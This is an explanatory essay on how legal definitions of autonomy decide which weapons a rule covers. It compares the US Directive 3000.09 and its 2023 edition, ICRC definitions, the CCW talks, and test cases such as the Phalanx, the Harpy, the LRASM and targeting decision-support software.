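# How definitions of autonomy decide which AI systems a rule controls

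## What a definition of autonomy does in a rule

In the broadest sense, an autonomous system is a machine that carries out a task without human intervention. Governments, armed forces and international bodies write rules about such systems. Some rules ban a class of weapons, while others require a review before a system enters service or a report after something goes wrong. Every rule needs a definition of autonomy to determine which machines it covers, but no single definition is generally accepted. Taddeo and Blanchard (2022), in *A Comparative Analysis of the Definitions of Autonomous Weapons Systems*, found twelve definitions proposed by states or international organisations for weapons alone, and these differ even on whether such weapons exist yet.

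Much of the drafting has happened in weapons policy. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) is a United Nations framework treaty with five protocols on specific weapons (Løvold, *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, 2026). Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so a single state can block a text, as Russia did in November 2026, according to Stanciuc's *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (2026). The parties created the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on lethal autonomous weapons systems at their Fifth Review Conference in 2016 (United Nations, *Final report*, 2025). The group's chair told a United Nations committee that it had agreed on elements of a possible instrument in September 2026. Two months after that agreement, the parties allowed two more years for proposals, which may be binding or optional, according to NPR's *Killer robots* (2026).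 The United States has its own policy, Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, which has sorted weapons by how much an operator decides since 2012. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) describes a White House memorandum that gave the Pentagon 90 days to review and update the directive.

### The scope clause

One part of a rule states which systems the rule covers. This is the scope clause. The rest states what people must do about those systems. A system outside the scope clause carries no duties under the rule, however strict those duties are. Suppose a city demands a permit, insurance and a yearly inspection for every autonomous delivery robot, and defines that as a robot which travels the pavement without a human operator. A firm whose staff steer its robots by video link owes the city nothing under this rule. The city could double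 the insurance and inspect every month, and nothing would change for that firm until someone rewrote the definition. (Other law, on negligence for example, would still apply to it.)

In *Defining the scope of AI regulations*, Schuett (2019) divides a rule's scope into what it regulates, whom it binds, where it applies and when. A definition of autonomy belongs to the first of these. Schuett also separates the clause that uses a term ("this regulation applies to AI") from the definition that gives the term its meaning ("AI means..."), which is usually elsewhere in the text. A reviewer has to read the two together, since a drafter can narrow coverage in either place. Neighbouring terms can narrow it further. In *Defining Technologies of our Time*, Adams, Bogen and colleagues (2026) warn that companion terms such as "deployer" or "high-risk system" often matter as much as the definition of AI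 itself.

Small changes in a definition's wording can move a system in or out of a rule. A US defence act of 2018 defines artificial intelligence through five elements, and part of the first covers a system that performs tasks "under varying and unpredictable circumstances without significant human oversight". If "significant" were deleted, a system whose supervisor glances at it once an hour would no longer fit those words, though another element might still cover it. Adams and colleagues report that later laws and bills often adopt this definition unchanged, by reference, and that drafters in general reuse definitions in laws with very different goals. As a result, wording that Congress wrote to help a defence department plan and budget can determine who owes a duty under an unrelated statute.

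Other laws hardly describe the technology and instead define their scope by the decisions a system influences. After ChatGPT was released in 2022, drafters revisited their capability-based definitions to make sure they covered the new systems. Adams and colleagues note that the decision-based definitions needed no update.

### Automation, autonomy and the loop

An automated machine carries out a task by fixed rules in conditions its designers foresaw. The simplest example is a landmine, which Taddeo and Blanchard call "automatic" because it pursues no goal and only reacts to a trigger, such as a footstep. Autonomy is a system's ability to carry out a task without human intervention, but rules differ in which task they refer to and in how much intervention a system can have and still count as autonomous.

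Nobody has settled where automation ends and autonomy begins. NATO calls a system automated if it follows predetermined rules to a predictable outcome, and autonomous if it decides and acts to reach goals, and its course may be unpredictable. Taddeo and Blanchard call an artificial agent autonomous if it can change its own internal states without the direct intervention of another agent. (In a neural network, the internal state is the configuration of nodes and weights at a given moment.) Programs that run on fixed rules can meet this definition, as can programs that learn. A fire-control program with fixed rules could therefore be automated under NATO's definition and autonomous under Taddeo and Blanchard's.

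The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian body that acts as guardian of the Geneva Conventions, has said that there is no clear technical distinction between automated and autonomous systems. The British defence ministry has gone further and called the assessment of autonomy subjective. Taddeo and Blanchard disagree and think computer science has a fairly clear understanding of the difference. They may well be right about computer science, but a drafter still has to write the chosen test into the rule, because an official cannot tell which test to apply from the word "autonomous" alone. Wyatt, in *So Just What Is a Killer Robot?*, separates truly autonomous weapons from "highly automated" ones. Under a rule that covers only autonomous weapons, anyone who can get a weapon classed as "highly automated" can exempt it from the rule.

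Military and academic writers also describe the human's position in terms of a "loop", the repeating cycle in which a system senses, decides and acts. With a human in the loop, the system waits for a person to approve a certain step before taking it. With a human on the loop, the system takes the step by itself while a person watches and can intervene. With a human out of the loop, nobody approves or supervises the step while the system operates. If the operator falls asleep, a weapon with a human in the loop does not fire, but a weapon with a human on the loop does.

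Just Security roughly equates "human in the loop" with the US category of semi-autonomous weapons, and "human on the loop" with operator-supervised autonomous weapons. The US directive treats operator-supervised weapons as one kind of autonomous weapon.

The loop terms describe control, which is separate from autonomy. Taddeo and Blanchard criticise the French definition, which requires a total absence of human supervision, for conflating the two. As they put it, automation makes human intervention unnecessary without making human control impossible. A machine that can finish a task without help may still operate under a person who can stop it.

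### Autonomy as a relation

Calling a machine autonomous doesn't specify which task it can do or which human's intervention it can do without. Autonomy can't be measured the way weight can. Anyone can put a drone on a scale, and the reading doesn't depend on what the drone is doing or who is watching.

Operation Spiderweb, the Ukrainian drone attack on Russian airfields in June 2025, shows why it matters which function a definition of autonomy covers. According to Just Security, each quadcopter could adjust its flight path after losing the radio link to its pilot, and could identify and prioritise targets with onboard computer vision. Operators still selected the final target groups on their screens, so the drones could fly without a human but shared the choice of targets with one. A 2018 GGE report made the general point in a passage that Taddeo and Blanchard reproduce: different functions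 of one weapon can have different degrees of autonomy, and a threshold based on technical criteria alone is hard to set.

The other blank is the human's role. The American defence company Anduril makes a drone called the Altius that can run a whole mission by itself. The company has marketed it as having an operator on the loop, but Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that once the drone has identified a potential target, the operator must make the final call to engage or abort, which puts the operator in the loop. Just Security concludes that the Altius could be an autonomous weapon but is reportedly run as a semi-autonomous one. The legal scholar Chris Jenks, whom Wyatt cites, prefers for this reason to speak of autonomy as a capability of the larger system that human and machine form together.

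A drafter who writes only "autonomous weapons are prohibited" leaves both blanks for someone else to fill, most likely the person who wants to field the weapon.

### Two ways to miss

A definition is over-inclusive if it covers systems that need not be regulated to achieve the rule's purpose, and under-inclusive if it misses systems that must be. Schuett finds both errors in existing definitions of AI. For example, a definition that covers systems able to achieve goals in the world includes a program that plays games, which needs no regulation. It excludes a self-driving car that cannot reliably identify pedestrians, because that car fails to achieve its goal, even though it is the vehicle a regulator should worry about most. A single phrase can therefore cause both errors, and making it broader or narrower will not fix them.

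New York City ran into over-inclusion. In 2017 the city council created a task force on "automated decision systems". According to O'Shaughnessy (2022), a city agency argued at a hearing that the proposed definition might cover spreadsheet formulas. The task force had set out to address how the city used such systems, but by the end of its eighteen months it was trying only to define which ones should be subject to oversight.

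Whether a definition makes either error depends on the rule's purpose, so a definition that suits one rule can fail in another. Adams and colleagues therefore assume that there is no single correct definition of AI. Schuett also requires definitions to be precise and practicable, among other things. He calls a definition practicable if people can apply each element with the information they typically have. This is hard to achieve for autonomy, because an inspector who examines a drone in a hangar may find little trace of the operator's part in a strike.

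### What the duties do to the definition

People argue about a definition with its consequences in mind. If a rule bans the weapons it covers, a state that owns or plans one has a strong reason to press for a narrower definition, because it would otherwise lose the weapon. Campaigners have a reason to press for a broader one. In a report that Taddeo and Blanchard quote, the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, predicted this and described the debate over definitions as driven by political and strategic motives. Wyatt expects states' definitions to keep diverging at least as long as the debate focuses on a ban. In 2017 the GGE discussed avoiding the problem with a working definition that would not prejudge which systems any future regulation might cover, but some participants thought even that was premature.

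A duty of review takes time and money but leaves the weapon in service, so a drafter can use a wider definition. Developers will still want their products outside it if a review delays a sale. A reporting duty is lighter still, but the New York spreadsheet example suggests that people may resist even a small duty if it applies to every formula in every office. Defence contractors often describe their products in whatever terms win contracts, according to Just Security, so the word "autonomous" in a brochure is weak evidence that a product is autonomous.

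### Four systems to test a definition on

People can agree on an abstract definition more easily than on which real machines it covers. Four kinds of military system make good test cases because each divides the work between human and machine at a different point.

A ship-defence gun, such as the American Phalanx, protects a vessel against incoming missiles. Because a crew may have only seconds to react, the gun has an automatic mode in which its radar detects and tracks approaching objects and the system fires at those that meet set criteria. A human overseer can override it.

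The operator of a homing missile chooses a particular aircraft or ship and fires, and the missile's seeker then steers towards it, correcting course as the target moves. Some newer drones do something similar in their last moments of flight. Early versions of the Switchblade 600, for example, could pursue a target the operator had selected even after the data link failed.

A loitering munition flies over an area while its sensors compare what they detect with a target profile, which is a general description such as a type of radar signal or the shape of a vehicle. When the sensors find a match, the munition dives on it. Israel's Harpy, which dates from the early 1990s, attacks radar emitters this way. The crew that launches such a weapon knows the area and the profile, but may not know which radar it will destroy.

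Targeting decision-support software combines data from sensors and intelligence reports and proposes targets or courses of action to a commander. The software carries no explosive itself. The commander formally decides, and other forces then carry out the strike. According to Just Security, AI in the war in Iran already automates or advises on steps that come before and after anyone fires a weapon.

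Whoever drafts or reviews a definition places each of these systems inside or outside the rule by making five choices:

1. Which functions count? A rule may look at everything a system does, or only at its critical functions, those that select and attack targets.
2. Where does selection end and engagement begin? The answer settles whether the human or the machine has chosen the target.
3. How absent must the human be? The threshold could be anything from no approval of each action to no possibility of intervening at all.
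4. Should the rule draw one line, or sort systems into levels, as the standard scale for driving automation does?
5. What decides coverage: what the system can do, what its maker meant it to do, or how people actually operate it?

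## Choosing the functions that count

A modern weapon performs dozens of tasks without human help, and nobody wants to regulate most of them. For example, an autopilot holds a drone level in a gusty wind, and a sensor warns that the battery is low. The drafter of a rule therefore has to name the tasks that matter before the word "autonomous" can determine which weapons the rule controls.

### The steps of an attack

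For weapons, the functions usually considered are the steps of an attack: find, identify, track, select, engage and assess. Military doctrines name and divide the steps differently, and the steps can overlap or repeat. Suppose a loitering munition is hunting for air-defence radars. It finds a radar when its antenna picks up the radar's signal. It identifies the radar by comparing the signal with a stored library, and tracks it by keeping a fix on its position while flying closer. If two radars match, it selects one of them. It engages by diving and exploding. Somebody then assesses the damage, perhaps with a camera drone, and decides whether to send another munition.

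The US directive of 2012 counts only two of these steps, selecting and engaging targets. Under the directive, a weapon is autonomous if, "once activated", it can do both without further human intervention. *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin and Verbruggen, 2017) presents this definition alongside a more open test that Switzerland proposed in 2016. The Swiss test covers weapon systems that can carry out tasks governed by international humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, and so partly or fully replace a human in the use of force. It names no steps, so whoever applies it must first work out which tasks the law governs.

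### The ICRC's critical functions

The ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* (2014), a statement to a meeting of experts, bases its definition on what it calls critical functions, which are acquiring, tracking, selecting and attacking targets. The ICRC worried most that humans might lose control over these functions, and so over the use of force. It therefore left out weapons whose critical functions a human operates by remote control. It deliberately kept the scope broad otherwise, because it thought weapons built with existing technology could raise the same concerns as future ones.

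The ICRC's *Views of the International Committee of the Red Cross* (2016) explained both parts of the definition. "Select" includes searching for, detecting, identifying and tracking a target. "Attack" includes using force against, neutralising, damaging or destroying it. The paper also listed weapons already in use that can do both without a human, including missile-defence systems, "active protection" systems that shoot down projectiles aimed at a vehicle, loitering munitions, and torpedoes that wait underwater for long periods before attacking. Sentry guns on borders fell outside the definition because a person still started each attack remotely.

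The ICRC saw this breadth as an advantage. If the definition includes weapons that armies already use, experts can study what makes some of them acceptable, such as a narrow task or a small area of operation, and apply the lessons to new designs. Others preferred a narrower definition that left out "highly automated" weapons, but the ICRC answered that those weapons raise the same legal and ethical questions.

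Five years later the ICRC (2021) described how an autonomous weapon works instead of listing sub-functions. After a person activates the weapon, it triggers a strike when its sensors detect something that matches a generalised target profile. The user doesn't choose the specific target, and may not know what it is or exactly when and where the strike will happen. The ICRC reduced this description to whether a person chooses the specific target.

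That question helps with a case the 2016 wording left unclear. A homing missile tracks and destroys an aircraft without help, and the 2016 definition lists tracking as part of selecting, so one could argue that the missile is autonomous. Under the 2021 test it is not, because the operator chose that particular aircraft. US policy would call the missile semi-autonomous.

The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), a position paper first published in late 2025, keeps the 2021 test and states that autonomy in navigation, or in "locking on" to a target that someone has already defined, does not make a weapon autonomous. It also excludes computer tools that help humans decide. The paper covers mines, as well as some loitering munitions and close-in defence guns like the Phalanx. A weapon doesn't need to use AI to be included. The ICRC therefore counts the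 landmine, which Taddeo and Blanchard class as automatic, as an unsophisticated autonomous weapon: nobody has chosen the victim.

The definition covers many weapons already in service because it depends on who or what chooses the target, and even a simple machine can do that. According to Boulanin and Verbruggen, engineers built the first automatic air-defence system, the Mark 56, during the Second World War.

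Under the same test, movement does not affect which weapons a rule covers. The ICRC told delegates that autonomy in movement or navigation was not relevant, so a drone that flies itself home is not covered if a pilot aims and fires its missiles. Movement still affects what a rule should require. According to the 2016 paper, the eventual target is harder to predict when a weapon roams over a wide area, and the ICRC wants a treaty to limit how long and how far autonomous weapons may operate.

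Such a broad definition is easier to accept because the ICRC does not want to ban all autonomous weapons (Al-Monitor, 2026). It proposes to prohibit unpredictable ones and those that target people, and to restrict the rest. A navy could therefore accept that its ship-defence gun is an autonomous weapon and still keep it.

The ICRC's vocabulary has spread to the negotiations. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* lists two papers in which the group's chair discussed the "critical functions" of autonomous weapons. In a February 2025 essay, researchers at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) wrote that the group's informal working description of such weapons adds identification to selection and engagement.

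| Definition | Find | Identify | Track | Select | Engage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 2012 | – | – | – | select | engage |
| ICRC, 2016 | search for or detect | identify | track | select | attack |
| ICRC, 2021 | – | – | – | select | apply force |
| GGE working description, 2025 | – | identify | – | select | engage |

None of the four mentions assessment. A longer list of steps does not always produce a wider rule, because the rule's scope depends heavily on whether "and" or "or" joins them. If a drafter writes "identify, select and engage", a weapon must do all three alone to be covered, and a manufacturer can avoid the rule by having a human confirm each identification. The wording "identify or select, and engage" may still cover that weapon. Sari (2026) argues that definitions should put less weight on these connecting words. Military doctrine treats target selection as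 a process that narrows a pool of candidates in several stages, and Sari argues that even a genuinely autonomous weapon does not automate all of them.

### Counting systems by function

Boulanin and Verbruggen's SIPRI survey shows how much coverage depends on the function a drafter picks. By April 2017 their dataset contained 381 military systems, each with autonomous functions in at least one of five areas: mobility, targeting, intelligence, working with other systems, and monitoring its own faults or fuel. Of these systems, 175 were armed, 195 were unarmed, and the status of 11 was unclear. The survey concentrated on twelve large arms-producing countries and drew on industry guides, company websites, news reports, interviews and YouTube videos. Boulanin and Verbruggen tried to find three independent sources for each system and graded the reliability of what they found.

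They found autonomy in mobility in 277 systems and in targeting in at least 154. Only 49 were known to be able to engage a target without a human operator's direct involvement. A definition based on mobility would cover more than five times as many of these systems as one based on engagement.

But most of the 277 were unarmed. Among armed systems the order is reversed, with 130 having autonomy in targeting and 83 in mobility. This is partly because air-defence systems use autonomy only for targeting. A weapons rule based on mobility would therefore cover many unarmed reconnaissance drones and miss air-defence systems such as the Phalanx.

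The 154 systems with autonomy in targeting also differ in what they leave to people. In 50, target-recognition software may detect, track, prioritise and even select targets, but a human operator decides whether to engage. The 49 that can engage alone are mostly defensive systems like the Phalanx, which crews generally supervise. For another 31 systems, mostly air defences, Boulanin and Verbruggen could not establish whether the software only advised or could also fire. If all 31 could fire, the number that can engage alone would rise from 49 to 80. Someone with only public information may be unable to apply even a clear definition.

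The survey counts types of system and gives little information about how many of each exist. It also leaves out guided munitions such as torpedoes and cruise missiles, because cataloguing them would have required a separate study. Since the ICRC's definition includes some missiles and torpedoes, 49 is too low an estimate of the types it covers. At least 89 countries already had automatic air-defence systems.

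These numbers are out of date, and nobody appears to have repeated the count across all types of weapon. Stop Killer Robots' *Increasing autonomy in weapons systems* (2022) examined ten examples instead. It reported more producers from China, Russia, Turkey and Eastern Europe, and found that nearly every country with a substantial arms industry was adding autonomous functions to its products.

The uses have also changed. In 2017 loitering weapons were the only offensive weapons known to find and attack targets by themselves, and in 2021 the ICRC still knew of no autonomous weapons in use against people except landmines. *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) describes what were probably the first killings by autonomous drones, in 2024, when ten drones struck a field near Bakhmut in eastern Ukraine and killed at least two combatants. According to the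 Ukrainian manufacturer, people selected the area and AI identified the targets within it, so the drones fall under the ICRC's definition.

### Software that proposes targets

Decision-support software can perform several steps of an attack without performing the last. It may flag a suspicious vehicle in hours of video, forecast where enemy troops will move, or recommend a target and a weapon to use against it. Blanchard and Bruun (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, point out that autonomous weapons operate only during a mission, whereas this software can also shape the goals and target lists set beforehand.

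Suppose a program puts a house on a target list on Monday. An officer approves the target on Tuesday, and the crew of an aircraft bombs it on Wednesday. The program has engaged nothing, and the aircraft has selected nothing. Under a definition that requires a machine to do both, neither is an autonomous weapon. (If the program could launch the strike itself, the program and the weapon together might be one.)

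Armed forces already use such software. Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024), in *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, review reported cases from the American Project Maven, the war in Ukraine, and Israel's campaign in Gaza, where the systems are called Gospel, Lavender and Where's Daddy. Rohrbach (2026) writes in *Maschine am Abzug* that AI already proposes which people to kill, while diplomats in Geneva are discussing whether it may also choose them and carry out the attack as part of a weapon.

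The argument for covering the software is that its errors can do the same harm as a weapon's. If a machine mistakes a farmer for a fighter, the farmer can die whether the machine fires or an officer acts on its advice. Blanchard and Bruun call the first risk direct and the second indirect, since in the second case a person has to act on the error. That person may be a weak safeguard, because people tend to trust a machine's output too readily, which psychologists call automation bias, and an officer can start approving recommendations passively. The Asser Institute's *Experts urge immediate safeguards on military use of AI Decision-Support systems* (2025) reports that a group of legal scholars urged states to regulate the software without delay. Boulanin and Verbruggen had already advised the GGE in 2017 to look beyond targeting and consider how armed forces use autonomy to process intelligence.

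Defenders of the software reply that a human still decides. *Do AI Decision Support Systems ‘Support’ Humans in Military Decision-Making* (Opinio Juris, 2024) quotes Frank Whitworth, then head of the US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, calling the Maven system a "tool for decision-making, not a decision-maker". This argument has some merit. Maps, informants and spreadsheets also influence target lists, and a definition that covered everything influencing a strike would include most of the people and tools in a headquarters. An officer can also prevent harm by rejecting a bad recommendation, but nobody can prevent it once a munition has chosen its own target and lost contact with its operator.

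But the reply holds only if the officer has the time and information to say no. Opinio Juris notes that commanders value the software partly for its speed, and that human biases can interact with those built into the machine. Whitworth's distinction is therefore a good reason not to call the software an autonomous weapon, but it does little to justify leaving the software unregulated.

The technical difference is also small. The ICRC observed in 2021 that many remote-controlled weapons could already identify, track or select targets. An army may need only a software upgrade or a change of doctrine to let them apply force on their own as well. The 50 decision aids in the SIPRI survey show that such systems were common even then.

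States could respond by widening the definition. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) bases its definition of AI weapons on how AI is involved in targeting, which could include software that never fires a weapon. The GGE's draft text of early 2025, however, would not have covered decision-support software, and the SIPRI essay warned that including it could reopen the question of what an autonomous weapon is and force the group to start over.

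Blanchard and Bruun set out three options for targeting software: include it in the existing talks on autonomous weapons, start a separate process, or make no special rules. They think the similarities and differences between the two technologies could justify any of these, and that the choice depends on political appetite. The duties favour a separate rule. For autonomous weapons, the ICRC proposes limits on the area and duration of operation and, where necessary, a self-destruction mechanism. These measures make little sense for a program on a server at headquarters. *AI-based targeting in armed conflict*, by the British campaign group Article 36, proposes duties that suit the software better, such as traceability, openness about which targeting functions a state uses, and a rule against making AI the primary basis for life-and-death decisions. A separate rule could have its own scope clause,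 based on influence over a targeting decision, and leave the definition of an autonomous weapon unchanged. It would also take time, because the new talks would have to begin by defining the software they cover.

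## Separating selection from engagement

A rule on weapons that "select and engage" targets works only if an official can tell the two acts apart. Engagement is easy to see because something fires or explodes, but selection is harder. A missile that turns towards a ship may be selecting it as a target or carrying out an officer's earlier order, and the turn looks the same either way. US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 relies heavily on this difference. The directive also has influence outside the United States, because its definition is the most frequently cited and, as Wyatt notes, campaigners for a ban used it as a starting point for their own.

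### The terms of the directive

Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued the directive in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). An amended version of the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2012) followed in May 2017, with the same list of excluded weapons, and a full reissue in January 2023. The reissued text, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), contains four definitions that work together:

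- An autonomous weapon system is one that, after activation, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator".
- An operator-supervised autonomous weapon system is an autonomous weapon whose design lets operators step in and stop an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur".
- A semi-autonomous weapon system is one that "is intended to only engage" individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected.
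- Target selection is the "identification of an individual target or a specific group of targets for engagement".

A semi-autonomous weapon may acquire, track and identify potential targets, point them out to the operator, rank the ones the operator has selected, time the shot and steer itself to impact. A person only has to decide which individual targets or specific groups to attack. A weapon can therefore find and strike a ship by itself and still be semi-autonomous, provided that a person chose that ship.

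The US directive excludes some systems regardless of these definitions, including mines, unguided munitions, munitions that an operator steers by hand, cyber capabilities and unarmed platforms. It therefore does not cover landmines, which the ICRC counts as autonomous weapons. It also does not cover anything that is not a weapon system, which leaves out most targeting software.

### What changed in 2023

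Several changes of wording in the new edition affect which systems the directive controls, although the Department of Defense's own news service fairly summarized the core of the directive as unchanged at its release (Garamone (2023), in *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*). The table compares the new edition with the department's original, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012).

| Point | 2012 | 2023 |
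|---|---|---|
| Who can intervene | a "human operator" | an "operator", defined as a person |
| Target selection | the "determination" that a target is to be engaged | the "identification" of a target for engagement |
| Specific target group | no definition | a discrete group; a class or type does not count |
| Supervised defence exempt from senior review | crewed bases and platforms, never against people | also uncrewed vehicles and vessels, and networked defence; materiel targets only |
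| Lost radio link | semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms must not pick new targets | the exemption no longer contains this condition |
| Waiver of senior review | cannot remove the legal review | no such exception |

The definition of a specific target group matters most. Under the 2012 text, a commander could have argued that "every tank of this model in the valley" was a specific group, so a munition that sought out those tanks was only semi-autonomous. The 2023 text rules out that argument because a particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific target group but a particular model of tank does not.

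The new definition of target selection is less helpful because it replaces "determination" with "identification". A determination is a decision, so under the 2012 wording it was fairly clear that an officer who decided to sink a certain ship had made a determination. "Identification" can also mean recognising something in a sensor image, which the directive expressly lets a semi-autonomous weapon do. A lawyer could probably use the words "for engagement" to distinguish the two meanings, but a drafter copying the definition would be safer with "determination".

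### Three weapons, step by step

Suppose an officer fires a homing missile at a ship 30 kilometres away. At 900 kilometres an hour, the missile takes two minutes to arrive, and a ship moving at 55 kilometres an hour travels almost two kilometres in that time. The missile flies to roughly the right place, switches on its seeker, searches a patch of sea and homes in on what it finds. Although the missile does the finding, tracking and striking, it is semi-autonomous because the officer selected the ship before launch.

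But a simple seeker can't distinguish the ship the officer meant from others. The directive deals with this by requiring the crew's procedures to maximise the probability that the only targets in the seeker's "acquisition basket", the area it can search when it switches on, are ones an operator has selected. This is easy on an empty sea, but in a shipping lane the same missile with the same software might home in on a tanker. Whether the missile counts as autonomous therefore depends partly on the traffic and on what the crew knows about it. One bad hit would not make it autonomous, since the procedures only have to make an error unlikely. The directive has a separate term, "unintended engagement", for force against something nobody meant to attack.

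The crew of a loitering munition like the Harpy chooses only a type of radar, and a type is not a specific target group. The munition identifies the individual radar, so it is autonomous.

Suppose a reconnaissance aircraft has found an air-defence battery of four vehicles, and the operator assigns that battery to the munition, which dives on whichever vehicle it detects first. The operator has selected a specific target group, so the munition is semi-autonomous under the US definition if its designers intended it to work only in this way. Its sensors still determined which of the four crews would die. The US definition is therefore a little more permissive than the ICRC's test of whether a person chose the specific target, under which the munition's classification is at least open to argument.

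The Phalanx gun is the easiest of the three to classify. In automatic mode, nobody on the ship picks out the incoming missile, so the gun is autonomous. It is also operator-supervised, because a sailor can stop it. The directive exempts most defensive guns of this kind from senior review.

### The dispute over an anti-ship missile

The Long Range Anti-Ship Missile (LRASM), which Lockheed Martin developed for the US Navy and Air Force, is harder to classify. In 2014, John Markoff described a 2013 test in the *New York Times*. A bomber crew launched the missile and directed it for the first half of the flight. The missile then broke off contact, selected one of three ships and hit it. The Pentagon classed the missile as semi-autonomous because it considered people sufficiently involved in the targeting.

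Whether the Pentagon was right depends on how the crew specified the target before contact with the missile ended. The missile was semi-autonomous if they had assigned it one particular ship to recognise among the three, or a particular flotilla from which it could select any vessel. If they had set it to attack any warship of a certain class, it was acting as an autonomous weapon. The flight and explosion would have looked the same to an observer on the shore in all three cases.

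The physicist Mark Gubrud thought the Pentagon's label concealed what the missile did. In a 2015 essay for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, "Semi-autonomous and on their own", he argued that the directive's middle category covers weapons that hunt for their targets without human control. A missile that has to work out which of several ships it was sent to destroy makes the decision that matters to the people on board. Heather Roff, whom Wyatt cites, objected more broadly that both "select" and "engage" are open to interpretation.

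The best-known defender of the distinction is Paul Scharre (2023), who led the working group that drafted the 2012 directive and later published a commentary on its successor. He and Michael Horowitz argued in a 2015 paper, *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, that the important question is whether a person decided to attack the specific targets the weapon engages. Armed forces have used homing munitions since the Second World War. A definition of autonomous weapons that included all of them would cover much of an ordinary arsenal and make it hard to discuss what is new.

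Scharre and Horowitz have the stronger argument about the category, because a human choice of a specific target gives everyone a standard for judging the strike. If an officer assigned a frigate and the missile hit a ferry, an investigator can establish that the missile made an error by comparing the result with the order. If the order was to hit any ship with a certain appearance, and the ferry fit that description, the missile did as instructed, and there was no intended ship with which to compare the ferry.

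Gubrud is right about the risk, though, because classing the missile as semi-autonomous does not make the people on the ferry any safer. The more a missile relies on its own recognition software in crowded waters, the more its safety depends on testing that software, and a rule based only on who selected the target does not measure how well the missile recognises it.

### What a machine does when it selects

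Military doctrine divides selection into several stages, whereas the examples so far treat it as a single act by a person or a machine. *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, 2026) traces these stages through NATO's procedure for planned strikes.

The alliance's governing council decides which sets of targets planners may consider. Analysts propose candidates, describe them and assess how much each matters to the enemy. Others check the intelligence, and reviewers validate each target by determining whether it is a lawful military objective and whether the rules of engagement allow an attack. Some candidates go on a no-strike list. Commanders rank the rest, and the unit that carries out the strike must confirm that the object it is about to attack is the approved target. For targets that appear suddenly, people apply similar criteria in a shorter process.

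A machine could in principle take over any of these steps, but Sari expects autonomous weapons to handle only some of the last ones, such as matching a detected object to a target profile, because a munition carries far less computing power and information than a headquarters. Before a Harpy searches for radars, for example, people have already decided that radars of this type are worth attacking and where to look for them, and the munition then finds one that fits.

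This leaves two ways to read "select". On a broad reading, selection includes the human choice of a category, so even the Harpy does not select targets entirely by itself. A manufacturer could then argue that no weapon meets a definition requiring selection without human intervention. On a narrow reading, selection is only the last step of finding an individual target. The Harpy then clearly selects alone, but the definition leaves out everything that people contributed. Sari would base the definition on how the operator and the system divide the work. The 2023 US text already does this in part, by specifying that choosing a type of target is not enough to make a weapon semi-autonomous.

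The division of work also has legal consequences. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective. Sari divides this duty into four parts: gathering information, assessing its reliability, deciding the object's legal status, and identifying which individual person or object is the target. An officer who fires a homing missile at a known warship can do all four before launch. A crew that releases a munition to search for a type of radar cannot complete the last part before launch, because nobody yet knows which radar will be the target. Sari concludes that the duty continues after launch, but reads the ICRC as requiring the operator to fulfil it completely before then.

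The same problem affects the duty to weigh expected civilian harm against military advantage, since that harm depends on where the target is. A radar beside a hospital may emit the same signal as one in a desert. The distinction between autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons therefore has a legal basis that does not depend on how sophisticated the machine is.

### What the label decides

A weapon that counts as autonomous and fits no exemption needs approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before the armed forces field it. In the 2023 edition, the under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both decisions. The third official is the under secretary for research and engineering for the first decision and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment for the second. The same review is required for a weapon with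 both an autonomous and a semi-autonomous mode, and for an approved weapon if a later change to its algorithms, mission or targets takes it outside the original approval.

The reviewers verify that the design lets commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The weapon must complete its attacks within the time and area that commanders and operators intended, and otherwise stop or ask for more input. Its targeting logic and planned use must account for risks to people and things that are not targets. The reviewers also look at test plans, protection against tampering and a legal review.

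The directive exempts four groups of weapons from this process:

1. Semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which they are intended to act as autonomous ones.
2. Operator-supervised weapons that defend bases with personnel, or crewed platforms, against sudden or massed attacks, and that fire only at materiel.
3. Operator-supervised weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles or vessels, again only against materiel.
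4. Autonomous weapons that apply non-lethal, non-kinetic force to materiel, such as some kinds of electronic jamming.

A Phalanx on a crewed destroyer is exempt under the second item. One on an uncrewed patrol vessel would have needed senior review under the 2012 text, but has been exempt under the third item since 2023. The gun would lose the exemption if a navy reprogrammed it to fire at swimmers, because people are not materiel. The Harpy fits none of the four items, so an American equivalent would need the full review.

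Exempt semi-autonomous weapons must still meet the requirements for testing, legal review and appropriate human judgment, but they do not need a decision from officials at the top of the department who are outside the programme. The service or agency developing a weapon is responsible for submitting it if it needs review, and the department's working group on autonomous weapons advises on whether it does, when asked. The 2023 edition does call for programmes to document any finding that a weapon is exempt, which at least creates a record inside the department.

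The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review "in cases of urgent military need". In 2012 the three reviewing officials had to request a waiver together, and they could not ask to drop the legal review. Since 2023 any one of the four officials may make the request, and the waiver can extend to the legal check within the senior review. A separate paragraph still requires the services to conduct legal reviews of their weapons, which limits the effect of the change. Congress has since required the department to notify the congressional defence committees within 30 days of any waiver, giving the reason, a description of the weapon and the expected duration, according to the Emerging Technology Observatory's summary of the law. The Institute for Law & AI lists the waiver policy among the notable provisions of the defence authorisation act for the 2026 fiscal year.

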